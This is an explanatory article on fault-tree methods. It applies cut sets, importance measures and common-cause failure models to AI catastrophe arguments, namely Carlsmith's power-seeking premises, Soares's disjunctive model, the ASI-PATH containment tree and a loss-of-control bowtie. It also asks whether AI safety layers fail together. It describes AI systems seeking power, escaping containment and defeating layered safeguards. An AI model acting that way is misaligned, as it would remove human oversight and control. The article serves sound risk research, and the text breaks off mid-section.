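An analyst who uses only average failure probabilities will underestimate the probability of larger cut sets more than that of smaller ones, even when the failures are independent. Suppose that the true failure probability of a type of pump is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.1. The average is 0.0505, which is the right figure for one pump. For two pumps, multiplying the averages gives 0.0026, but the average of the two possible products is 0.0050, about twice as high. For three pumps, the average of the possible products is about four times the product of the averages.

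### Which events matter most

A basic event can belong to many cut sets, so a list of cut sets does not directly show how much each event matters. Importance measures show this by comparing three values of the top event's probability. P is the current value, P₁ is the value if the basic event is certain to occur, and P₀ is the value if it cannot occur.

- Fussell-Vesely importance is (P − P₀) / P, roughly the share of the risk that comes from cut sets containing the event.
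- Birnbaum importance is P₁ − P₀, the difference that the event makes to the probability of the top event. Lundteigen and Rausand also define it as a derivative, the rate at which the top event's probability changes with that of the basic event.
- Risk achievement worth is P₁ / P, the factor by which the risk rises if the event is certain. Russell and colleagues call it the risk increase ratio.

For the pressure switch in the tank example, P is 3.5016 × 10⁻⁵ before rounding. If the switch cannot fail, only {K2} and {T} remain, so P₀ is 3.5 × 10⁻⁵. If it is certain to fail, then R, K1 and S1 each become enough to burst the tank, and P₁ is 1.95 × 10⁻⁴. This gives:

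- Fussell-Vesely importance: (3.5016 × 10⁻⁵ − 3.5 × 10⁻⁵) / 3.5016 × 10⁻⁵ = 0.0005
- Birnbaum importance: 1.95 × 10⁻⁴ − 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ = 1.6 × 10⁻⁴
- Risk achievement worth: 1.95 × 10⁻⁴ / 3.5016 × 10⁻⁵ = 5.6

Making the switch perfectly reliable would reduce the risk by only 0.05%, but running the system with a broken switch would make a rupture more than five times as likely. An engineer would therefore use the Fussell-Vesely figure to decide where to spend money on improvements, and the risk achievement worth to decide whether the system may run while the switch is broken.

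Birnbaum importance does not depend on the event's own probability, which makes it useful for finding single points of failure that seem unlikely. The tank's own failure, T, accounts for only 14% of the risk, compared with 86% for K2, but both have a Birnbaum importance of almost 1. If the estimate of T's probability is too low, the estimated risk of a rupture will be too low by almost the same amount.

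These measures can also reverse a ranking by cut-set order. In the system with two pumps and ten valves, the pumps form the smallest cut set, so a list sorted by order puts them first. But if every component fails with probability 0.1, the Fussell-Vesely importance is 21% for each valve and 12% for each pump. Each valve also has a higher Birnbaum importance and risk achievement worth than each pump, because it belongs to 36 of the 120 valve triples.

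## How the choice of basic events changes cut-set order in AI risk models

The order of a cut set depends on both the system and how the analyst divides an accident into basic events. Analysts of AI catastrophe have not agreed on how finely to break events down, and writers have divided the same argument into three, six or seven events. Comparing orders between models therefore requires knowing how each author chose the events.

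### Splitting, merging and taking as given

The hot-water tank ruptures if the relief valve fails (A) and at least one of three faults keeps the flame burning (B, C or D). If these events are independent and each has a probability of 0.1, the probability of rupture is 0.0271.

An analyst could split A into two conditions, that the relief valve seizes and that nobody notices before the heating fails. Both must hold, so every cut set now has order three. The probability of A is the probability that the valve seizes times the probability that nobody notices given that it has seized. If these are 0.2 and 0.5, A still has a probability of 0.1 and the risk is unchanged.

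Splitting a basic event raises the order of its cut sets only if the new conditions go under an AND gate. If the analyst instead divides A into two alternative causes, such as corrosion and a blocked outlet, the tank has six cut sets, all still of order two.

Merging basic events can instead reduce the number of cut sets and their order. Combining B, C and D into one event, "the flame stays on", with a probability of 0.271, leaves one cut set of order two. Adding the relief valve to the merged event reduces the order to one.

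The analyst can also take a condition as given. If the analyst assumes the flame has stuck on, the relief valve is a single point of failure. The resulting probability is conditional, so the analyst must multiply it by the probability that the flame sticks on to recover the original risk.

| Description of the tank | Minimal cut sets | Probability of rupture |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Three of order two | 0.0271 |
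| Relief-valve failure split in two | Three of order three | 0.0271 |
| Heating faults merged | One of order two | 0.1 × 0.271 = 0.0271 |
| Everything merged | One of order one | 0.0271 |
| Flame stuck on taken as given | One of order one | 0.1, or 0.0271 after multiplying by 0.271 |

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) examines whether AI systems might permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He considers "APS" (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems, which make plans, understand what they could gain from power over humans, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or political strategy. His argument has six premises, and he estimates the probability of each given that the earlier ones are true.

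| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
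| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's argument, drawn as a fault tree, is one AND gate with six inputs, so it has one cut set of order six. Multiplying the probabilities does not assume that the premises are independent, because each probability is conditional on the earlier premises. Carlsmith published the resulting estimate of about 5% in April 2021 and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022.

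Carlsmith's appendix restates the argument with three premises by omitting the one about incentives and merging the last three. He gives the new premises probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The probability of premise 3 falls from 40% to 35% because it no longer assumes strong incentives. The product is 4.6%, which he also rounds to 5%. Halving the order from six to three therefore hardly changed the result, whereas replacing his probabilities with low or high ones gave results from about 1% to 40%.

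Other writers have divided the argument differently. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes seven conditions in its text, but users of its interactive calculator for the argument enter six probabilities. It also suggests a version with three. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) includes a separate claim that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or deployment. Carlsmith's first premise combines three properties of APS systems, and listing them separately would give a cut set of order eight.

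Even the count of six depends on how the premises are read. Power-seeking AI cannot permanently disempower humanity unless it has sought power, so premise 5, read as a complete event, already includes premise 4. The law of absorption would then remove premise 4 as redundant. The premises count as six basic events only if each stands for the further step it adds, which is how Carlsmith assigns the probabilities.

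Carlsmith also acknowledges that a catastrophe could happen even if some of his six premises are false. For example, researchers might build APS systems out of curiosity despite weak incentives, or somebody might deploy a dangerous one by accident. Each of these routes is another cut set, so his 5% is a lower bound. He would add one or two percentage points to account for them.

### Soares's list of things that must go right

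The EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls a model conjunctive if a disaster requires several conditions together, and disjunctive if any one of several is enough. Its examples are Carlsmith's model, which is conjunctive, and one from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, which is disjunctive.

Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, puts the probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI) leads to ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. He thinks preventing this requires a strategy for deploying AGI that keeps the world from being destroyed, a solution to the technical problem of alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), and organisations that function well enough to manage AGI safely. If failing to meet any one of these requirements is enough for ruin, each such failure is a minimal cut set of order one.

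The probability of ruin can be high even if no single failure is nearly certain. If each of the three requirements has a 50% chance of being met, given that the others are met, the chance that all three are met is 12.5% and the probability of ruin is 87.5%. The probability of ruin exceeds 90% once each requirement's chance falls below about 46%.

The order of one also depends on what the tree takes as given. A failure to solve alignment harms nobody unless somebody builds AGI, so adding "somebody builds AGI" as a basic event would raise every cut set to order two. Carlsmith's first premise is a similar event. Taking it as given would reduce his cut set to order five and raise his original estimate from 5.1% to 7.9%, which is still far below Soares's figure.

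The two trees also differ in substance. If safe APS systems turn out to be easy to build, Carlsmith's third premise is false and the catastrophe he describes does not happen, even if everything else goes badly. In Soares's tree, a bad deployment strategy could still be enough for ruin.

Carlsmith's appendix restates his argument in positive terms to say that humanity avoids the catastrophe if at least one of the six premises is false, which has a probability of about 95%. This gives six minimal path sets of order one, but the catastrophe still requires all six premises to be true, so the restatement does not turn his argument into Soares's.

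*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* gives reasons for both structures. Soares's view makes more sense if many groups are developing AGI and any one of them could cause a catastrophe. Somebody would then need to build a safe AGI first and use it quickly to remove the danger. The argument against this view is that humanity has survived earlier threats without a clear path to complete security. Many experts think it's plausible that humanity will muddle through, and a list of things that must all go right leaves little room for that. The article concludes that analysts should be uncertain about which structure is correct.

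A fault tree can also combine AND and OR gates. The EA Forum's entry describes a disaster that happens if two conditions hold together or if a third holds alone. That tree has one cut set of order two and one of order one.

### ASI-PATH and its undecided gates

Barrett and Baum (2017), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, present a fault tree called ASI-PATH. It starts with a "seed AI" that can repeatedly improve itself. During a process called takeoff, this becomes an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. The ASI then gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world and uses it to cause a global catastrophe. An AND gate joins six conditions:

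- Superintelligence from takeoff is possible.
- Humans create a seed AI.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters the ASI from acting unsafely.

With these as basic events, ASI-PATH has one cut set of order six, as does Carlsmith's argument. The shared order does not make the two catastrophes equally likely or even the same event, since ASI-PATH includes deterrence but not incentives and Carlsmith's argument does the reverse. Barrett and Baum assign no probabilities because they consider many of the values highly uncertain.

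The tree breaks down some conditions in more detail than others, depending on whether earlier researchers had described the steps. One way to create a seed AI is to emulate a whole human brain, which the tree represents as three events under an AND gate: scanning the brain, translating the scan into a digital model and running the simulation. A "self-improvement specialist", an AI that is good at AI research but worse than humans at most other things, is a single event. Cut sets that involve brain emulation therefore have two more events than those that involve the specialist. This doesn't make brain emulation less likely, because the specialist would also require several steps that the tree does not list.

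Barrett and Baum were unsure how measures to make the AI's goals safe would combine. They list four kinds that developers could build into the seed AI before takeoff: safe goals, stable goals, openness to further training, and other measures. Trainers could also take measures during takeoff. In the tree, one gate combines failures of the four kinds of measure before takeoff, and a higher gate combines that result with failure during takeoff. They label both gates "AND/OR?".

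Safe goals may be useless if they don't stay stable, so the failure of one measure might be enough to cause a catastrophe. But an AI that accepts further training might not need safe goals at the start, so a catastrophe might require both measures to fail.

The table shows the minimal cut sets for each combination of gates, counting each kind of failure as one basic event. The probabilities are illustrative and assume that the five failures are independent.

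| Higher gate | Lower gate | Minimal cut sets | If each failure has probability 0.1 | If each has probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | AND | One of order five | 0.00001 | 0.03 |
| AND | OR | Four of order two | 0.034 | 0.47 |
| OR | AND | One of order four, one of order one | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| OR | OR | Five of order one | 0.41 | 0.97 |

The order and the probability change together here because each row represents a different assumption about what is enough for failure. When each individual failure has a probability of 0.1, the choice of gates changes the overall probability of failure by a factor of about 40,000. Barrett and Baum suggest assigning a probability to each combination of gates. If all four combinations are equally likely and each individual failure still has a probability of 0.1, the average overall probability is 0.14, and three quarters of that comes from the last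 row.

These orders apply only to the failure to make the AI's goals safe. A catastrophe also requires the other five conditions, so even a single point of failure in this part of the tree belongs to a cut set of order six or more in the whole tree.

The text is also inconsistent about containment. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on takeoff fail "or" if containment of the resulting ASI fails, but in the next sentence they write that an ASI gains its advantage if a seed AI takes off "and" nobody contains the resulting ASI. They define containment as any measure that keeps an ASI from gaining that advantage. The second version fits this definition, because there is no ASI to contain if the limits on takeoff work.

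The tree has six ways for the limits to fail and two ways for containment of the superintelligence to fail. If any one of these is enough to make its side fail, joining the two sides with "or" gives eight cut sets of order one for this condition, and joining them with "and" gives twelve of order two. If each side fails independently with probability 0.1, the condition is met with probability 0.19 under "or" and 0.01 under "and".

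### A bowtie model and the independence assumption

A bowtie diagram has the top event in the middle. The threats that could cause it are on the left, with the safety layers meant to stop them. The consequences are on the right, with measures to limit them. A June 2026 bowtie model has the loss of human control over advanced AI as its top event. Five of its six threats have three preventive layers each, and the sixth has two. The top event requires a threat to occur and all of that threat's layers to fail, so the model has five cut sets of order four and one of order three. It multiplies the probabilities in each set as if the layers failed independently.

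The effect of this assumption is easy to see with illustrative numbers. Suppose that a threat has a probability of 0.2 and each of three layers fails with probability 0.55. If they are all independent, the probability of losing control through this threat is

0.2 × 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.033

Another analyst might merge the layers into one event, "the safeguards fail", and again estimate its probability as 0.55. The cut set then has order two, and its probability is 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.11, more than three times as high as with separate layers.

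The increase comes from the 0.55 estimate for the merged event, not from merging the layers. The correct probability for the merged event is the probability that all three layers fail. If the layers are independent, this is 0.166, which gives 0.033 again. An estimate of 0.55 implies that whenever one layer fails, the others fail too. The true probability could lie between these two cases. If the second layer fails in 80% of the cases where the first has failed, and the third in 90% of the cases where both have failed, the result is 0.2 × 0.55 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.079.

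*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) observes that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook dependencies between events. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) similarly states that most current models assume independence, and that this is rarely justified. It notes that AI capabilities tend to improve together, so a system that is good at creating malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Multiplying separate probabilities for these two steps would make an attack seem less likely than it is.

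### Choosing the basic events

Boeing's rule is to stop breaking events down at the level where a probability can be substantiated. In an AI model, this means splitting an event if there is better evidence about its parts than about the whole. Experts at a workshop described by Jackson and colleagues doubted that the available data justified more complex models, and warned that fine detail can give a false sense of accuracy when the evidence is poor.

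Extra events also create more dependencies to consider, since a model with n events has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Dividing Carlsmith's first premise into its three properties would raise the number of events from six to eight and the number of pairs from 15 to 28. The split may still be worthwhile if the properties have different causes or if people could prevent one without preventing the others.

The right level of detail depends on what the model is for. Jackson and colleagues distinguish asking whether an AI system has crossed a risk threshold from asking which safety measures would work best. A model used to compare safety measures must represent the steps they act on. If it merges monitoring and shutdown into "the safeguards fail", it cannot show which one to improve.

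An event that affects several parts of the tree should remain a separate basic event. In the aircraft with two engines and one fuel tank, running out of fuel is a single point of failure. If the analyst's only basic events are "engine 1 fails" and "engine 2 fails", running out of fuel is counted as part of both, and the tree has just one minimal cut set, of order two. Merging events can therefore hide a single point of failure as well as create one. The same could happen in an AI risk model if two safety layers rely on the same monitoring system and its failure is merged into theirs.

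Each event also needs a definition clear enough that two people would agree on whether it has happened. Carlsmith concedes that his premises are too imprecise for a prediction market, although the $1 trillion threshold makes premise 4 more definite than the rest. According to *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, some researchers who reviewed his report were reluctant to accept his way of dividing the argument at all, so the model has no overall estimate for a few of them.

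The branches of a model meant for comparing cut-set orders should have similar levels of detail, and its author should list the conditions taken as given. In ASI-PATH, for example, an analyst could merge the three steps of brain emulation or break down the self-improvement specialist into comparable steps.

### Does multiplying many stages bias the estimate?

Some critics argue that dividing a catastrophe into many stages makes it seem less likely than it is. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". Carlsmith, who cites Yudkowsky, describes three ways it could affect his own estimate.

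People may hesitate to give any stage a very high probability. Suppose an event is certain to happen, but a forecaster gives each stage only 90%. Dividing the event into ten stages gives an estimate of 35%, and dividing it into twenty gives 12%. The same habit has the opposite effect on a list like Soares's. If ten things must go right to avoid ruin and each is given a probability of 90%, the estimated probability of ruin is 65%.

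People may also fail to fully imagine that the earlier premises are true. By premise 5, they have to picture a world in which AI systems have already caused over $1 trillion of damage despite efforts to prevent it. If they are still thinking of today's world, they may give too low a probability, which has the same effect as treating dependent safety layers as independent.

The remaining problem is that the catastrophe may happen even if some premises are false. The multiplication may then be correct, but the tree is missing other cut sets. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* suggests its three-step version partly because a longer chain is more likely to leave out alternative routes.

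Carlsmith replies that using few premises, or estimating the final probability directly, can hide necessary conditions. Some events do require many things to happen, and a bias in one method does not show that another is better. He used a three-premise version to check for these biases, and it gave nearly the same answer. But he deliberately made the two sets of probabilities consistent, and he admits that he was used to thinking in terms of six premises. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that the original estimate was unbiased.

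A more useful check would be for different people to estimate the same event at different levels of detail. If one group's stages multiply to 5% and another group gives the whole event 20%, at least one estimate is wrong. The groups can then look for a stage that someone estimated without assuming the earlier stages had happened, or for a route to the event that the chain left out.

Analysts should compare means, because splitting an event can lower the median estimate even when the mean stays the same. If the probability of each of two stages is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, and the two values are independent, the product is 0.04, 0.16, 0.16 or 0.64, with a mean of 0.25 and a median of 0.16. When *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* adds increasing uncertainty to Carlsmith's six probabilities, the median risk falls from 5% to about 0.75% while the mean hardly changes, so someone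 who looked only at the median would mistake greater uncertainty for lower risk.

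## Common-cause failures and the models that estimate them

AI risk models that treat safety layers as independent repeat a mistake that nuclear engineers have tried to correct since the 1970s. A reactor may have two or three identical pumps for the same job, but one faulty part, maintenance error or flood can disable them all. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several components fail from one shared cause. The shared cause adds a minimal cut set of order one to a system that otherwise seems to fail only if two or three components fail.

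### Shared causes that belong in the tree

When analysts can identify a shared cause of failure and trace its effects, they add it to the fault tree. They account for the remaining shared causes with a parameter estimated from failure records.

The aircraft with two engines and one fuel tank is an example of the first method, since running out of fuel is its own basic event in the tree. Ruijters and Stoelinga treat the power supply of a two-processor computer the same way.

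Other shared causes are harder to draw in a fault tree. A technician may set the switches on both pumps wrongly because the procedure contains an error, or both pumps may have bearings from the same bad batch. There are too many such possibilities to list, and most have no failure data of their own, so analysts estimate their combined effect.

The two methods can overlap. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the database that Idaho National Laboratory keeps for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The database sorts causes into five groups: component, design, environment, human and "other". The last group includes failures due to the state of another component, such as a diesel generator that stops because its fuel tank is empty. An analyst counts such failures twice if the fault tree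 already has a basic event for the empty tank and the common-cause parameter also includes them.

Digital control systems need both methods. Two redundant computers may contain the same software error, which is a common-cause failure in the usual sense. A single control system may also fail and disable several pumps and valves that depend on it. Ma and colleagues say analysts should model this second dependency explicitly in the tree.

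### The beta-factor model

Karl Fleming, an engineer at the company General Atomic, proposed the beta-factor model in the mid-1970s. It divides each component's failure probability, Q, into two parts. One part comes from causes that affect only that component, and the other from causes that disable every component in the group. Beta (β) is the shared fraction:

- Probability of failing from a shared cause: βQ
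- Probability of failing alone: (1 − β)Q

For two pumps, let A and B be their separate failures and S the shared cause. Both pumps fail if

(A + S) · (B + S) = S + A·B

The aircraft's tree has the same form, with the fuel in place of S, but here S stands for all the causes that the analyst has not drawn. If A, B and S are independent, the probability that both pumps fail is approximately

βQ + (1 − β)²Q²

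With Q = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is 0.00000081. The probability that both pumps fail is therefore about 0.0001, a hundred times the 0.000001 that multiplying 0.001 by itself would give. Nearly all of the risk comes from the single event S, even though S causes only one in ten failures of an individual pump.

A third identical pump changes the second term to (1 − β)³Q³ but leaves the first as it was:

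| Number of identical pumps | All fail, if independent | All fail, β = 0.01 | All fail, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.000001 | 0.0000110 | 0.0001008 |
| 3 | 0.000000001 | 0.0000100 | 0.0001000 |

With β = 0.1, the third pump reduces the risk by less than 1%, whereas it would reduce the risk by a factor of a thousand if the pumps were independent. Halving each pump's failure probability, Q, also helps less. It cuts the risk for a pair to about half if β stays the same, compared with a quarter if the pumps were independent.

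The model needs only one parameter, which makes it easy to use when data are scarce. *UK Experience of Developing Alpha Factors for Use in Nuclear PRA Models* (Rowlands and El-Shanawany, 2014) describes it as the normal approach for Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors, although analysts there had begun to consider a more detailed model.

### Shared causes that disable only some components

The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause disables every component in a group. This assumption makes no difference for a group of two pumps, but in a group of three, a shared cause might disable two and leave the third working.

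The multiple-Greek-letter model adds a parameter for each further component. Beta is now the probability that a failed component shares the cause of its failure with at least one other. Gamma (γ) is the probability that at least two others have failed from that cause, given that at least one has. A group of four also needs delta (δ), and so on. For three components, the probabilities are:

- One particular component fails alone: (1 − β)Q
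- One particular pair fails from a shared cause: ½β(1 − γ)Q
- All three fail from a shared cause: βγQ

The factor of ½ is there because each component belongs to two pairs. Setting γ to 1 gives the beta-factor model again.

Suppose that records for groups of three identical pumps contain 113 failure events. In 108 of them one pump failed, in three of them two pumps failed from a shared cause, and in two of them all three did. That makes 108 + 6 + 6 = 120 failed pumps. Twelve of these failed along with another pump, so β is 12/120, or 0.1. Six of those twelve belonged to a triple failure, so γ is 0.5. If Q is 0.001, the two models give these results:

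| Outcome | Beta-factor model | Multiple-Greek-letter model |
|---|---|---|
| All three pumps fail | 0.000100 | 0.000050 |
| At least two pumps fail | 0.000102 | 0.000127 |

The beta-factor model overestimates the probability of cooling failure by a factor of two if one pump is enough to cool the reactor. If the reactor needs two pumps, the model underestimates that probability because it leaves out shared causes that disable exactly two.

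The alpha-factor model uses the same records but counts events, whereas the multiple-Greek-letter model counts failed components. Alpha-k (αₖ) is the fraction of failure events in which exactly k components fail:

αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

Here nₖ is the number of events that disabled k components, and m is the size of the group. In the example, α₁ is 108/113 = 0.956, α₂ is 3/113 = 0.027 and α₃ is 2/113 = 0.018. The two models describe the same failures, and an analyst can convert either model's parameters into the other's. The main advantage of the alpha factors is that they count an event that disables three pumps as one observation, while the Greek-letter parameters count it as three failed pumps. Treating those as three separate observations would make the estimate look more certain than it is.

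In either model, the analyst must decide which components form a group. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes a common-cause group as components that are usually similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. It also warns that uncertainty in common-cause modelling can exaggerate the potential for such failures.

### Values from US reactors

Idaho National Laboratory's web page *CCF Parameter Estimates*, last updated in May 2024, lists the estimates from 2006 to 2020 as current. Ma and colleagues write that the next update, planned for 2026, will use data from 2011 to 2025.

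For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, α₂ is 0.0107 in a group of two, so about one failure event in 93 disables both pumps. Converting this figure to β depends on how the operators test the pumps. If they test both at the same time, β is the share of failed pumps that failed together:

β = 2n₂ / (n₁ + 2n₂) = 2α₂ / (1 + α₂) = 0.021

Testing the pumps on alternate dates gives twice as many separate occasions to detect a shared cause. The same number of shared failures then implies half the probability per occasion, so β equals α₂, or about 0.011. *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates* (Degonish, 2026) notes that the standard guidelines for the model distinguish between these two testing schemes. With Q = 0.001, the probability that both pumps fail is about 0.000022 under simultaneous testing and 0.000012 under alternate testing. Both are well below the result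 for β = 0.1, but 12 to 22 times as high as they would be if the pumps failed independently.

The chance that the second pump is also affected depends on why the first one failed. Ma and colleagues give an α₂ of 0.0152 for design faults, 0.0194 for human error and 0.0347 for environmental causes such as debris or extreme temperatures. All three are above the overall value of 0.0107, which is a weighted average that also includes the two remaining groups of causes. An operator therefore has more reason to check the second pump if debris stopped the first than if a part wore out.

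These figures also depend on the prior, a distribution of plausible values that statisticians base on a wider set of failures and then update with the records for the component in question. The value of 0.0107 comes from a single prior for all types of component. Ma and colleagues prefer newer estimates that use separate priors for pumps, valves, strainers, generators and everything else. The separate priors lower the alpha factors for pumps by about 10% to 70%, depending on the type of pump and failure, and raise many of those for valves.

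When there are very few failures, the estimate stays close to the prior. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) corrects an earlier version that included plants with only one turbine-driven auxiliary feedwater pump, where two such pumps cannot fail together. Only five plants had two or more, and between 2006 and 2020 they had no common-cause failures of these pumps and at most one independent failure in each category. The published values were therefore the same as the prior or close to it.

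Data are becoming scarcer for other components too. The database averages 32.8 common-cause events a year for 1997 to 2001 but only 3.3 a year for 2017 to 2020. Events that disabled a whole group fell from 5 a year to one every two years. Ma and colleagues expect this decline to make the parameters harder to estimate. Even a record of 100 events with no shared failures doesn't rule out an α₂ of 0.03, which would produce such a record about 5% of the time.

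### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Redundant computers that run identical copies of a program offer no protection against errors in the program, because every copy produces the same wrong output from the same input, so β is 1 for these errors. In the 1970s, computer scientists proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification and the system uses the majority output. If the teams' mistakes were independent, three versions that each failed once in 1,000 cases would produce a wrong majority about three times in a million.

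John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to write the same program. It had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked separately and received 15 sample cases for debugging. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from every program.

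Knight and Leveson ran the 27 accepted programs on a million further inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 were correct in more than 99.9% of cases. But at least two programs failed on the same input in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as would be expected if the programs failed independently at their individual rates. In two cases, eight programs failed together. Programs from one university also failed on the same inputs as programs from the other, so contact between classmates cannot explain the whole result.

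The average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. Across all 2,925 possible groups of three programs, at least two of the three failed on an average of 37 inputs. Using three versions therefore reduced failures by a factor of about 19, but if the programs had failed independently, only about one input in the million would have caused such a failure. When one program failed, a particular second program also failed about 2% of the time, a beta factor similar to that for reactor pumps.

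Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained in 1985 why even programmers who never communicate can produce programs that fail together. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on input x. The probability that two independently written versions both fail on a random input is the average of θ², which is

(average of θ)² + variance of θ

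The two versions fail independently only if every input is equally difficult. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each version fails on 7% of those but never on the others. Each version then has a failure probability of 0.0007. Both fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.000049, which is a hundred times the product of their failure probabilities. The shared cause is the difficulty of some inputs to the problem that the programmers were asked to solve.

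Knight, Leveson and Susan Brilliant examined the faults and found that some fitted this explanation. Several programmers had made equivalent mistakes in difficult parts of the problem. In other cases, different programs had different mistakes that happened to affect the same unusual inputs.

Algirdas Avižienis, who had developed N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and his colleagues argued that Knight and Leveson had not followed a proper N-version development process in their experiment. Critics also said that the students lacked experience and that the acceptance tests were too weak. Better testing might have removed some of the shared faults. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only whether separately written programs fail independently, and had not claimed that multiple versions were useless. They had also warned in their original paper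 that the result might not extend to other programs.

The critics' objections make it unsafe to apply the experiment's figures to professional software. But they do not justify assuming independence, since a stricter process might reduce shared faults without making the remaining failures independent. Anyone who multiplies the failure probabilities of several versions needs evidence that those versions fail independently.

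### What diversity and separation achieve

Diversity means using components that differ in design, manufacturer or method of operation, so that one defect is less likely to affect them all. Separation means placing components apart or behind barriers, so that one fire or flood is less likely to reach them all. Both aim to reduce β, whereas adding another identical component does not reduce it. In the earlier example, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the failure of a pair about nine times less likely, while adding a third identical pump makes almost no difference.

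A diverse backup can be worthwhile even if it is less reliable. Suppose an engineer replaces one of the two identical pumps with a different type that fails five times as often but shares no causes of failure with the remaining pump. The probability that both fail is 0.001 × 0.005 = 0.000005, compared with about 0.0001 for the identical pair. In practice some shared causes will remain, and staff can make new mistakes with the extra training, spare parts and procedures that a second design requires.

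Each measure protects only against certain causes. Two identical pumps can have the same manufacturing defect even if they are in separate rooms, and a flood can disable two different pumps if they share a room. A reactor may have some feedwater pumps with electric motors and others with steam turbines, so that a loss of electricity does not stop them all. But the part that moves the water may be similar in both types, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission puts these parts in one common-cause group regardless of what drives the pump.

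For software, Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended Eckhardt and Lee's model in 1989 to programs written by different methods. With θ and φ for the difficulty of an input under each method, the probability that both programs fail is

(average of θ) × (average of φ) + covariance of θ and φ

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard under both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard under one tend to be easy under the other. When it is negative, the two programs fail together less often than independent ones would. The benefit of using two methods therefore depends on whether they have different weaknesses. Using different people or programming languages helps only to the extent that it changes which inputs are hard.

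### Causes missing from the data

Analysts estimate a common-cause parameter from past failures, so it covers only causes that have occurred in the plants that supplied the data, at the rates seen there. Suppose two pumps fail together with a probability of 0.000022, the figure for US pumps tested at the same time. If a new control program adds a one-in-10,000 chance of disabling both, the total rises to about 0.00012, more than five times the estimate. Even decades of records on pumps with older controls would not show this added risk.

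Extreme events cause a similar problem, because a parameter estimated from routine pump tests does not reflect how pumps fail in a flood or earthquake. Vaishanav, in *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation for External Hazard Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, argues that common-cause errors that are negligible for the accidents a plant was designed to withstand can become significant in more severe ones, because dependent failures are then more likely. The tsunami that flooded emergency generators at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011 was one such shared cause. An analyst who identifies such a hazard should draw it in the tree and estimate how likely each component is to fail when it strikes.

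The database also records common-cause events separately for each reactor unit, although one site may have several units. Ma and colleagues report a concern that applying its parameters across units would exaggerate the risk, because equipment in different units probably has less in common in most cases. That is plausible for a maintenance error by one crew, but a flood or a shared water intake can affect the whole site. Idaho National Laboratory plans to search for events that affected diesel generators, service-water pumps or water strainers in more than one unit, and to estimate separate parameters for them.

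## Whether AI safety layers fail together

Nuclear engineers can estimate how often two pumps fail together because plants have kept failure records for decades. AI developers have no comparable records, although both Google DeepMind and OpenAI appeal to defence in depth. In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) recommended that developers of the most capable AI systems adopt defence in depth and use multiple independent measures. One of their examples shows why independence matters. In 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation process. That bomb had four safety mechanisms, but the crash caused three of them to fail. The fall disengaged one and the break-up of the aircraft disabled two, leaving a single switch to prevent the explosion.

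Dung and Mai (2025) ask in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* whether the same could happen to alignment techniques. They compare one technique that fails with probability 0.01 with a stack of ten that each fail with probability 0.1. If the ten fail independently, the probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, it is 0.1. Most real cases lie between these extremes. If a tenth of each technique's failures are shared by all ten (a beta factor of 0.1), the probability that they all fail is about 0.01, so the stack is no safer than the single technique.

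### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

Dung and Mai examine seven ways of making an AI system safe through its training or design:

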